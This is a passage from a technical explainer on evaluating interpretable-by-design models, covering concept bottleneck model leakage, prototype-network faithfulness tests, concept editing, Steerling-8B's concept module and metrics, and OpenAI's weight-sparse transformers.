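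The extra accuracy came from the probabilities. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far its image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also carries information about what the digit looks like. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone classified 86% of the digits correctly.

### Hard concepts and side channels

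A soft CBM passes probabilities or other continuous values to its final step, while a hard CBM passes only 0s and 1s. With hard concepts, the zebra and the tiger both get a 1 for "striped", and accuracy falls to 50%, the highest possible using that concept alone.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the two kinds on the bird photographs. The final step of their hard CBM learns from the true concepts, so it cannot learn to use a code in the probabilities. For a new photograph, the model draws a 0 or 1 for each concept according to that concept's predicted probability, repeats this 200 times and averages the outputs. In an autoregressive version, the model also uses the concepts already drawn to predict each new one, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with fur has no scales.

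| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, parts trained separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, trained jointly, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, trained jointly, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the soft model almost never got all the concepts right, but it still identified 82.1% of the birds. The autoregressive model was nearly as accurate without the leak. The comparison somewhat favours the hard models, which trained for longer and ended in a two-layer network rather than the linear layer used in the soft models.

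Hard concepts reduce accuracy far more when they contain little information about the answer. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six CBMs on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and only 40 concepts, all names of parts. A classifier given the true part labels reached about 12% accuracy. The three hard CBMs reached 9% to 10%, and the three soft ones reached 71% to 75%. So about 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy came from information that the part labels do not contain, even though these models predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy.

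Mahinpei and colleagues add that even hard (yes-or-no) concepts can leak information. A modest number of random hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect, because each concept divides the space of images in two, and together these divisions locate an image fairly well.

A side channel carries information that the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues added 100 unnamed yes-or-no values to their hard bird model and trained it on only some of the named concepts. The side channel closed the accuracy gap with the soft model. They also trained a small network to estimate the unnamed values from the named ones, so a user can run the model without the extra information and get an answer that depends only on named concepts.

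Comparing the model with and without the side channel shows how much the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I(y; c) is the mutual information between the answer and the concepts, which is how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(y; c, x) is how much knowing both the concepts and the input reduces it. A score of 1 means the input adds no information beyond the concepts, and a score of 0 means the concepts are useless for the task.

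*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts side channels as a form of leakage, but the coverage condition treats them differently from leakage through the concepts. A side channel lowers coverage because the named concepts do not explain its contribution to the output. In the zebra model, the leaked information counts as part of the contribution of "striped", so coverage is complete. A developer who reports only coverage could therefore improve it by closing a side channel and letting the same information leak through the concepts.

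### Measures of leakage

*CBM-Bench* uses a measure from 2025 called concept-to-label leakage (CTL). For each concept, it compares the model's value ĉ with the true label c:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the concept. In the zebra example, with equally many zebras and tigers, the true label is always "striped", so it gives no information about the animal, but the model's value identifies the animal with certainty. CTL is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 reduces CTL to 0.

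Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard CBMs and more in soft ones. They suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much a soft CBM can leak. The PartImageNet results are evidence against relying on that limit, since soft models with near-perfect concept accuracy got most of their task accuracy from information outside the part labels.

CTL can miss leakage because it scores each concept separately. Havasi and colleagues describe a model that gives "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs. If both values also rise and fall together from photograph to photograph, neither is much use alone for identifying the animal, but the difference between them is. CTL can also miss leakage because it compares the amount of information, not its content. If "curved beak" tracks the bird's habitat, and habitat is as informative about the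 species as beak shape is, CTL is 0.

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes this kind of leakage, about the answer, from leakage between concepts, where the value for one concept carries extra information about another. *CBM-Bench* measures part of the leakage between concepts with a purity score. For each true concept, it finds the two model values that match best and takes the gap between their scores. A large gap means only one value represents the concept. Hard CBMs scored higher than soft ones on all three datasets. But the calculation does not check whether the best match has the right name, so swapping the names "red wings" and "crest" leaves the purity score unchanged.

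*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a form of shortcut learning that occurs when the concepts do not contain everything the input reveals about the answer. That description fits the digits and PartImageNet better than the birds, where Havasi and colleagues found leakage even though their completeness score rated the concept set as complete. They attribute this leakage to an ordinary CBM predicting each concept independently of the others, which loses information that a soft model can recover by leaking.

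*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that nothing in a standard CBM keeps unrelated information out of a concept's value. It proposes a minimal CBM, which adds a training term to remove that information. When Alshami and colleagues tested this design on the birds, it had the highest task accuracy of the CBMs, at 74%, but its concept accuracy was 72%, compared with 95% to 96% for the others.

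### Models that bypass their concepts

Another test replaces all the concepts with irrelevant ones and retrains the model. If accuracy barely changes, it did not depend on the concept names. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) did this with terms from Roman law and with random strings of letters in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. CBMs with a linear concept layer still classified over 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. The final layer can undo the concept layer's mixing of its inputs, as it can with random concepts.

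The CBM-Suite framework puts a ReLU inside the concept layer. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the concept layer and the final layer are no longer equivalent to a single linear layer. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points.

The results show that the change makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, which is a weaker claim than Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that it forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The model's accuracy was about 85% with relevant concepts, so it was still roughly 60% with irrelevant ones, when guessing would give 1%. A ReLU does not stop a value from carrying more information than its name describes, and the concept network that leaked in the digit experiment also contained ReLUs. The final models also learn from the scores of an ordinary classifier, which raised accuracy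 from 82.3% to 85.5%. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to check these models for leakage.

CBM-Suite also rates a set of concepts before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept matches an image, and CBM-Suite calculates how evenly the scores spread over the 100 best matches. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, and lower numbers mean that a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law concepts 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller for the birds, where the scores were 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55. This measure can help a developer discard a bad list of concepts, but it cannot show how a trained model will use the concepts.

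### Whether the highlighted patch drives a prototype match

A person who sees a prototype network's pair of matching patches naturally assumes that the network compared what is visible in them.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNet, the network that identified the clay-colored sparrow. They took photographs in which the network correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then changed the pixels by at most about 3% of the brightness range to move the match elsewhere. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, in one example with a higher similarity score than before. People could not see the pixel changes, and the network still identified the species correctly.

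A second experiment used ordinary image compression instead of noise designed to fool the network. The researchers compressed the training photographs for 100 of the 200 species with the JPEG format at 20% quality, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. They then tested photographs of those species with and without compression. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed ones. The network had relied partly on traces of compression, which a user could not tell from a pair of matching heads. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

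The location of the patch can also mislead. ProtoPNet compares features from a late layer, and each feature depends on a wide area of the photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how much the area around the patch affects the match. They draw a box around the strongest part of the match, and an algorithm changes only the pixels outside it to weaken the match as much as possible. If the box contains everything the match depends on, the match should not weaken.

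The activation change is the fraction by which the similarity falls, so a fall from 4 to 1 scores 0.75. The location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes as a fraction of their combined area. The benchmark also records how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one, and how much accuracy the model loses.

These scores show that the surroundings can change a match, but they don't establish that the surroundings determined the match in the original photograph. Even a perfect score does not rule out the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found, because compression also leaves traces inside the box. Sacha and colleagues also propose a training penalty that compares the match on the whole photograph with the match when only the highlighted patch is visible.

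In a related check on CBMs, *CBM-Bench* measures what share of a concept's heat map falls inside the region that people marked for that concept. With Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc method for making heat maps, the share was 26% to 40% on the birds, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on a third dataset, Pascal-Part. With a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, the share on the birds rose to between 53% and 68% for the same models. A low score could therefore result from the heat-map method rather than the model. Using a post-hoc method to test a built-in explanation raises the same doubts about faithfulness that the built-in explanation was supposed to avoid.

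### Editing concepts

Researchers can test a CBM by replacing its concept values with the true ones, a few at a time, and measuring task accuracy after each step. If the model uses the concepts as their names suggest, accuracy should rise. Havasi and colleagues found that accuracy rose for hard CBMs but fell quickly for soft CBMs whose final step was trained on predicted concepts. These soft models still made mistakes even with every concept corrected.

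A model can fail the test without leakage. If its final step received only values between 0.1 and 0.9 in training, it may respond badly to a 1 because it never received that value, which violates the validity condition. Limiting each concept to its usual range helps, but the combination of values may still never have occurred in training.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid CBM on the birds with only 22 named concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed values. An extra training term penalised wrong answers the model gave after all the named concepts were set to their true values. The model responded well to corrections and classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a strict CBM with the same 22 concepts.

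Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the named concepts lack and leaves each concept's own information where an edit can change it. In practice, important concepts are often missing, and a strict CBM then loses accuracy and still offers only a partial explanation.

The paper also compares the five concepts with the largest weights for each species in each model. On average, the hybrid and strict models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict models from different training runs shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the strict model. So the extra term did make the hybrid model weigh the named concepts much as the strict model does.

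That comparison leaves out the other 517 values in the hybrid model. Their weights may be small, but their contributions can add up, and the 26-point gap suggests that these unnamed values matter a lot. The hybrid model may be the better choice for a birder who wants to correct it. Someone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature has more reason for concern, because that feature could be among the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate worry but says it applies to neural networks in general.

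In the same paper, Espinosa Zarlenga also took an ordinary network, picked 22 neurons and overwrote them with the true concept values during training. The network had no bottleneck, and its training objective did not require those neurons to predict the concepts, but it still learned to respond properly to edits. A good response to an edit therefore shows that the model uses the value a person enters, but not what the model relied on before the edit.

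Deletion tests remove concepts one by one, starting with those that affect the right answer most. In *CBM-Bench*, hard CBMs lost accuracy fastest on the bird dataset, so their outputs depended on fewer concepts. CEM, a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers, was the least sensitive to deletion on all three datasets. These tests show how concentrated the evidence is among the concepts, but they can't detect a misnamed concept, because changing its name wouldn't change the result.

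Alshami and colleagues also combine several scores into an "intervention risk":

risk = CTL + (1 − share of the heat map in the right region) + (1 − purity)

They call it a heuristic. None of its three parts comes from an actual edit, so it cannot replace an editing test.

### Removing parts of the input

A removal test measures how much part *i* of the input matters by the change in the score without it:

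αᵢ = score(x) − score(x without part i)

A researcher who removes part of an input has to put something in its place. If they cover a bird's head with a grey square, the network's score may drop because the head is missing, or because the image is now out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. Madsen and colleagues note that zero values and random words cause the same problem in language models, so the measured effect may reflect how a model handles strange inputs rather than what the missing part contributed.

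Their solution is to replace some of the words with a special mask symbol during training and have the model learn to fill them in. Masking a word later then gives the model a familiar kind of input, which satisfies the validity condition. Only the developer can prepare a model this way, and an outside tester usually has to work with the model as it is. Sacha and colleagues avoid blank patches in their tests by making limited changes to the pixels, but those changes are unnatural in another way.

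Removal can also mislead when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a model answers "cardinal" whenever it finds either a crest or a black face. If an image shows both, hiding either one alone doesn't change the answer, so testing one part at a time would rate both as irrelevant. Hiding them together would show that they matter, but testing every pair among 100 parts takes 4,950 tests.

### Data with known causes

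With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which features a good model should use. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by generating the data themselves, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did with images of coloured shapes. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, lets researchers remove one body part and see whether the explanation correctly ranks its importance.

Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was "yes" if at least two of them were. They gave a jointly trained CBM only two of the concepts. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The CBM scored 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the true values of the two concepts.

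The CBM must have passed on information about the missing concept. Each of its two concept values predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent and the AUC should have been 0.5. The researchers also added an unnamed value to hold the missing concept, but it did so inconsistently. The learned weights also made one of the concepts look more important than it was in the true rule.

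A researcher can know what causes the label without knowing what the model uses. On FunnyBirds, a network could identify a species from the tail even if the designers meant the beak to distinguish it. A test that compares explanations with the designers' intention would then penalise an explanation that correctly reported the tail. To find out which parts the model uses, the researcher has to change the bird's parts and observe how the model responds.

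A test called SUB does this for bird CBMs, using synthetic images in which one attribute of a bird is replaced with another. Alshami and colleagues ran it on six models trained on real photographs. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and correctly dropped the old one in 50% to 61%. Five of the six had at least 95% concept accuracy on photographs of real birds. Alshami and colleagues think the models had memorised which attributes go with each species, so they still predict a species' usual attributes when one has been changed. Some of the failure may come from the synthetic images, which differ from the training photographs in more than the swapped attribute.

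## How one interpretable language model was evaluated: Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, has 33,732 named concepts, compared with 112 in the bird models from the previous sections. It also writes text instead of choosing a species. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. In June 2026, Madsen and colleagues published its task scores, four measures of its interpretability and the results of an editing test.

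### The concept module

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and can fill them in any order. For each blank, 32 layers of a transformer produce a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W* to give every possible token a score, called a logit. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

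h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each concept has a value kᵢ between 0 and 1, and a direction Kᵢ, which is a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. The model multiplies each direction by its value and adds the results, so k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. Madsen and colleagues include them because a fixed list of names cannot cover everything in a text. The residual ε is whatever remains.

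The final step only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a token *y* splits in the same way, with W_y as the weights for that token:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the model has to complete "The cardinal raised its …". With invented numbers, the split for two possible tokens might look like this:

| Source | Points for "crest" | Points for "hand" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "birds" | 1.5 | −0.5 |
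| Named concept "Catholic clergy" | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| All unnamed concepts | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The model prefers "crest", and a reader can see that "birds" contributed 1.5 points to it.

The concept names come from an automated pipeline called Atlas. Mistral-Small, an existing language model, tagged passages from 6.6 million documents. The team grouped about 14 million different tags into clusters, and Mistral-Small named the clusters. A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training text. During training, Steerling-8B learns to predict missing tokens and to match these labels. It also learns to use the unnamed concepts for information that the correct named concepts leave out, with as little overlap as possible.

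### What the exact split guarantees

The residual is *h* minus the two concept parts, so the three parts always sum to *h*, and the columns in the table would add up for any set of concepts. If someone replaced every concept direction with a random one, the residual would change to make up the difference and "crest" would still score 6.0. Barbiero's 33-line version of the architecture subtracts the concept part from the hidden state in one line and adds it back in the next.

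The effect of an edit therefore depends on whether the program recalculates the residual afterward. If the residual keeps its old value, doubling the value of "birds" adds 1.5 to the logit for "crest". If the program recalculates the residual, its contribution falls from 0.8 to −0.7 and the logit stays at 6.0. The model passes the causal test for intrinsic interpretability only if the residual stays fixed.

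A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The training procedure partly addresses this objection. It randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, which pushes the model to rely on its concepts. Early in training, it also often replaces the model's own concept values with the labels, so that the final step learns from values that match the concepts' names. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual entirely from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

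A researcher could measure how much the finished model depends on its concepts by deleting the residual and counting how many tokens change. In the toy example, "crest" would drop to 5.2 and "hand" to 5.3, so the output would change. Neither Barbiero nor the forum post tested the model's explanations, and no independent test seems to have appeared.

The 32 layers that produce *h* are as opaque as the network *g* in a CBM. The model can still be inherently interpretable under Madsen and colleagues' narrow definition, which covers only particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a token.

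The model offers two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each input token mattered by comparing it with the mask symbol used in training. The other retrieves training passages similar to the output, though Madsen and colleagues state that this similarity does not show that a passage caused the output. Their four measures of interpretability cover only the concepts.

### Task scores with and without the module

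Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In February, Guide Labs had claimed in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model's results were in range of those from models trained on 2 to 7 times more data.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
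|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

The six models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points behind, or 11% in relative terms. That matches the company's description of "within approximately 10%". The gap is larger after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests. On a different set of six benchmarks, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. Madsen and colleagues consider this result competitive for the amount of computation used.

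These comparisons can't show what the concept module costs, because the models also differ in data, training method and computation. A second experiment isolates the module. The team trained two kinds of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, each with and without the module. They trained several sizes at four computation budgets and fitted a curve to the best prediction loss at each budget:

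loss = a × C^α

C is the amount of computation, and a more negative α means the loss falls faster as C grows. For the left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. According to these fits, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 13% without the module and by 15% with it. For the models that fill in blanks, the reductions are about 11% without the module and 15% with it.

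Madsen and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of including the module does not grow with scale, and the experiment supports this for the range they tested. They do not conclude that concepts help a model learn. In the smallest models, the module holds 89% of all parameters, which puts those models at a disadvantage that shrinks as the rest of the network grows. In Steerling-8B, the module holds only 4%.

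Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in the experiment. The fitted formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the formula extrapolates fairly well for models with the module. There was no ordinary 8B model for comparison, so this result doesn't show how well the same network would have done without the module.

### Four measures of the concepts

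The table gives the four measures after each stage of training. Mid-training was a further run on 150 billion tokens to repair weaknesses from the first stage.

| Measure | Better if | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
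| Known concept alignment | Higher, maximum 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

**Concept loss** measures whether the model detects the labelled concepts in new text. The labels apply to whole passages, so Madsen and colleagues first combine the values for concept *c* at each of the *T* blanks in a passage:

p_c = 1 − (1 − k_c,₁)(1 − k_c,₂) … (1 − k_c,T)

They then compare p_c with the label y_c, which is 1 if the passage has the concept and 0 if not:

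concept loss = −average over all concepts of [y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c)]

A score as low as 0.002 is easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,732 labels for any passage are 0. In the company's own check, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would score about 0.0022. Because the reported 0.002 is rounded, readers can't tell how much better the model does than such a module.

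The labels are also imperfect. Mistral-Small rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present. People who rated smaller samples in the pipeline gave scores about 0.4 higher.

**Independence loss** measures whether the named and unnamed parts carry overlapping information. Let Φ be a table with the named part k̂ at each of *m* blanks, and Ψ the same for the unnamed part û, both with their averages subtracted:

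independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(m − 1))

The hidden state has length *d* = 4,096. The loss is zero if no number in one part is linearly correlated with any number in the other. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the final step is also linear. If the parts overlapped, the split could attribute information from named concepts to unnamed ones.

The value of 1.546 is hard to judge because the measure has no upper limit and depends on scale. Doubling the size of both parts multiplies the value by 16 without changing how the parts are related. The measure can still show changes within one model if the scale stays similar. The rise to 2.863 after instruction tuning suggests more overlap. Madsen and colleagues suspect that concepts become harder to predict because answers differ more from the text around them than passages in ordinary documents do.

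**Concept contribution** is the share of a logit's size that comes from concepts rather than the residual:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "crest" in the toy example, this gives (1.2 + 4.0) / (1.2 + 4.0 + 0.8) = 0.87, close to the real model's average of 0.876. But the two named concepts contribute only 1.2 of the 6 points, or 20%, while unnamed concepts contribute 4.0. A model could score 1.0 without using any named concept, so the real model's average does not measure how much of a typical output the named concepts explain.

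A small residual can also decide the output, as it does for "crest" and "hand". Madsen and colleagues measure logits rather than the length of ε because they want to know how much of the prediction the concepts are responsible for. That is a sensible goal, but the concepts' share of a logit doesn't measure how often they decide the output.

**Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's direction favors words that fit its name. The team finds the tokens whose logits the direction raises most, those with the highest K_c·W_y. They give Mistral-Small these tokens with the concept's name and description, and it rates the match from 1 to 5. A 3 means that some of the tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and a 4 means that most of them fit. The average rating was 3.77 across a random sample of concepts, so some individual concepts may match badly.

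The judge is the same model that wrote the names and descriptions. Madsen and colleagues defend using a judge with a study in which people gave the names good ratings. That study tested the names against words from labelled text, not against the directions that Steerling-8B learned.

Training directly rewards the properties behind the first three measures, so good values mainly show that the training worked. Madsen and colleagues included alignment because no pretraining objective directly rewards it. But during part of mid-training, an extra objective trains the model to produce words associated with a concept when someone adds that concept's direction. Alignment had already reached 3.73 before this objective was introduced, so most of it came from pretraining.

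One of the team's smaller experiments shows why a separate measure of this kind is needed. They trained two models that differed only in how often training replaced the predicted concept values with the labels. This rate fell to 50% for the first model and to zero for the second. Both models had about the same prediction loss and scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, but alignment climbed to about 3.7 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second.

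None of the four measures shows whether a person could follow the explanation. After mid-training, the model uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so the explanation of one logit can have 160 entries. Madsen and colleagues set this limit because there would otherwise be thousands, but 160 is far more than the five concepts that Srivastava and colleagues thought a person could inspect without much effort. An explanation of a whole passage adds up the contributions over all its tokens and may involve even more concepts. A display could show only the largest few, but concept contribution does not measure how much those few account for.

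Madsen and colleagues say that a model trained for interpretability should be measurably more interpretable than one trained without it. Their measures cannot test this, because they require concept values and directions that an ordinary model does not have. The ordinary models in the scaling experiment therefore have a prediction loss but no interpretability scores. Madsen and colleagues argue that built-in concepts remove a difficulty of post-hoc methods, which must first establish that a direction found inside a network corresponds to a concept. This explains why they chose to measure how well the built-in concepts work, but it does not show whether the model is more interpretable than an ordinary one.

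### How the measures change with scale

Madsen and colleagues also fitted curves to the four measures in the smaller models that had a concept module. All four improved as computation increased. One formula uses only the amount of computation C:

measure = e ± A × C^(−β)

Here *e* is the value the measure approaches with unlimited computation. This formula explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models. A second formula, which treats the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately, explained 62% to 94%. Larger models did better mainly on concept loss and independence loss, while more training text mainly improved alignment. A developer with a fixed budget therefore cannot optimise all four measures at once.

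The team used both formulas to predict the results for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Prediction from computation | Prediction from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the independence loss as better than predicted, which is true of the simpler formula's prediction. But the loss was about two and a half times the 0.624 predicted by the formula that fits the smaller models more closely.

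More training did not always help within the main run either. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the last third. The team attributes the rise to its training schedule, which by then blanked out most of the text and relied less on the labels.

The trend is encouraging because it suggests that larger models don't use their concepts less. But these four measures cannot show whether people find larger models easier to understand.

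### Steering compared with prompting

Steering means pushing the model's output towards or away from a concept without changing the prompt. Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to the hidden state of every blank at a chosen layer and every later one. They adjust the strength so that the largest possible effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. Steering acts on layers before the concept module, so it does not directly test the split of the logits.

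They tested 72 random concepts. For each one, the model continued a fixed opening for 128 tokens, and Mistral-Small rated the result from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean combines the two averages:

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

The combined score is low if either score is low, so a method cannot do well by repeating the concept in garbled text. For comparison, the team also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

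| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, neither method | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but damaged the writing, so prompting did better overall. Mid-training raised the steering score to 1.148, close to the pretrained model's prompting score of 1.156. The prompting score may also have risen with mid-training, so these figures do not show that the two methods are equally good in the mid-trained model.

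The harmonic mean of the averages also hides differences between texts, since a method could produce some that are fluent but off-topic and others that are on-topic but garbled. When the team calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, steering scored 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after.

The test revealed a problem that the other measures had not detected. For about a third of the concepts, the pretrained model's concept value stayed near zero no matter how strongly the team added the direction. Yet the model already scored 0.851 on concept contribution and 3.73 on alignment. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining never included added directions, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

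They added such edits to mid-training, along with objectives that reward the model for activating the added concept and for producing words associated with it. In a shorter comparison, training with these edits gave a harmonic mean of 1.189, while the same training without them gave 1.088. The edits hardly changed task scores.

This makes the model easier to control but makes the steering test weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily reasons, because Espinosa Zarlenga's network without a bottleneck also learned to respond to edits.

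In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied ordinary language models and found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered towards their own task, but steered towards an unrelated one when added together. These results show that successful steering at one strength is not enough to establish what a direction means. However, Hewitt searched for these directions deliberately, so Steerling-8B's concepts may not behave this way.

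Suppressing a concept shows more directly that its name can omit part of what it does. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the contribution of the concept "academic and commercial publishing", words about publishing became less likely, as intended. But unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept normally lowers their logits. The team now subtracts only the contributions that raise a token's logit, which prevents this side effect, but the concept still lowers the logits of those unrelated tokens in ordinary use. Known concept alignment cannot detect these reductions, because the judge is given only the tokens that a concept raises most.

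## Comparing an interpretable model with an ordinary model explained afterwards

The four measures of Steerling-8B's concepts do not apply to ordinary models. To find out whether a design makes a model easier to explain, researchers need a measure that works for both kinds of model.

### Benefit as a matched difference

The benefit of a design is a difference between two scores:

benefit = Q(designed model, its own explanation) − Q(ordinary model, best post-hoc explanation)

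Q can be any measure of explanation quality that applies to both models, such as the share of outputs that people predict correctly in forward simulation. Suppose people correctly predict 80% of a CBM's outputs from its concept values. The same people might predict 78% of an ordinary network's outputs from a heat map, and 75% with no explanation, because most of the birds are easy to recognise. The bottleneck's benefit is then 2 percentage points, although 80% looks good on its own.

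The subtraction is fair only if the two models are otherwise alike. A birder can predict the outputs of a very accurate model just by naming the bird, so a gap in accuracy changes Q even if neither explanation helps. Different training data or more computation can also change what a model learns. Longer explanations can include more of the calculation, so both explanations should use the same number of concepts, features or connections. A developer can also make almost any interpretable design look beneficial by comparing it with a weak post-hoc method.

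Researchers often cannot match both computation and task loss, because many interpretable designs learn less from the same amount of computation. Matching computation shows what a company would gain or lose by adopting the design, while matching task loss shows whether the design makes the same ability easier to explain, regardless of how much computation it needs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same training budget for its ordinary and weight-sparse models, with 5 billion tokens and the same optimisation settings, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI matched task loss.

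### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training. For comparison, they also trained dense models, ordinary transformers with nearly all their weights nonzero.

They wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In a third, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the next symbol should be ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

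For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. The parts it can remove, called nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each node has an on-off switch, and switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The algorithm learns switch settings that minimise

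task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges. The team's main measure is the average number of edges over the 20 tasks (a geometric mean, so that one huge circuit does not dominate).

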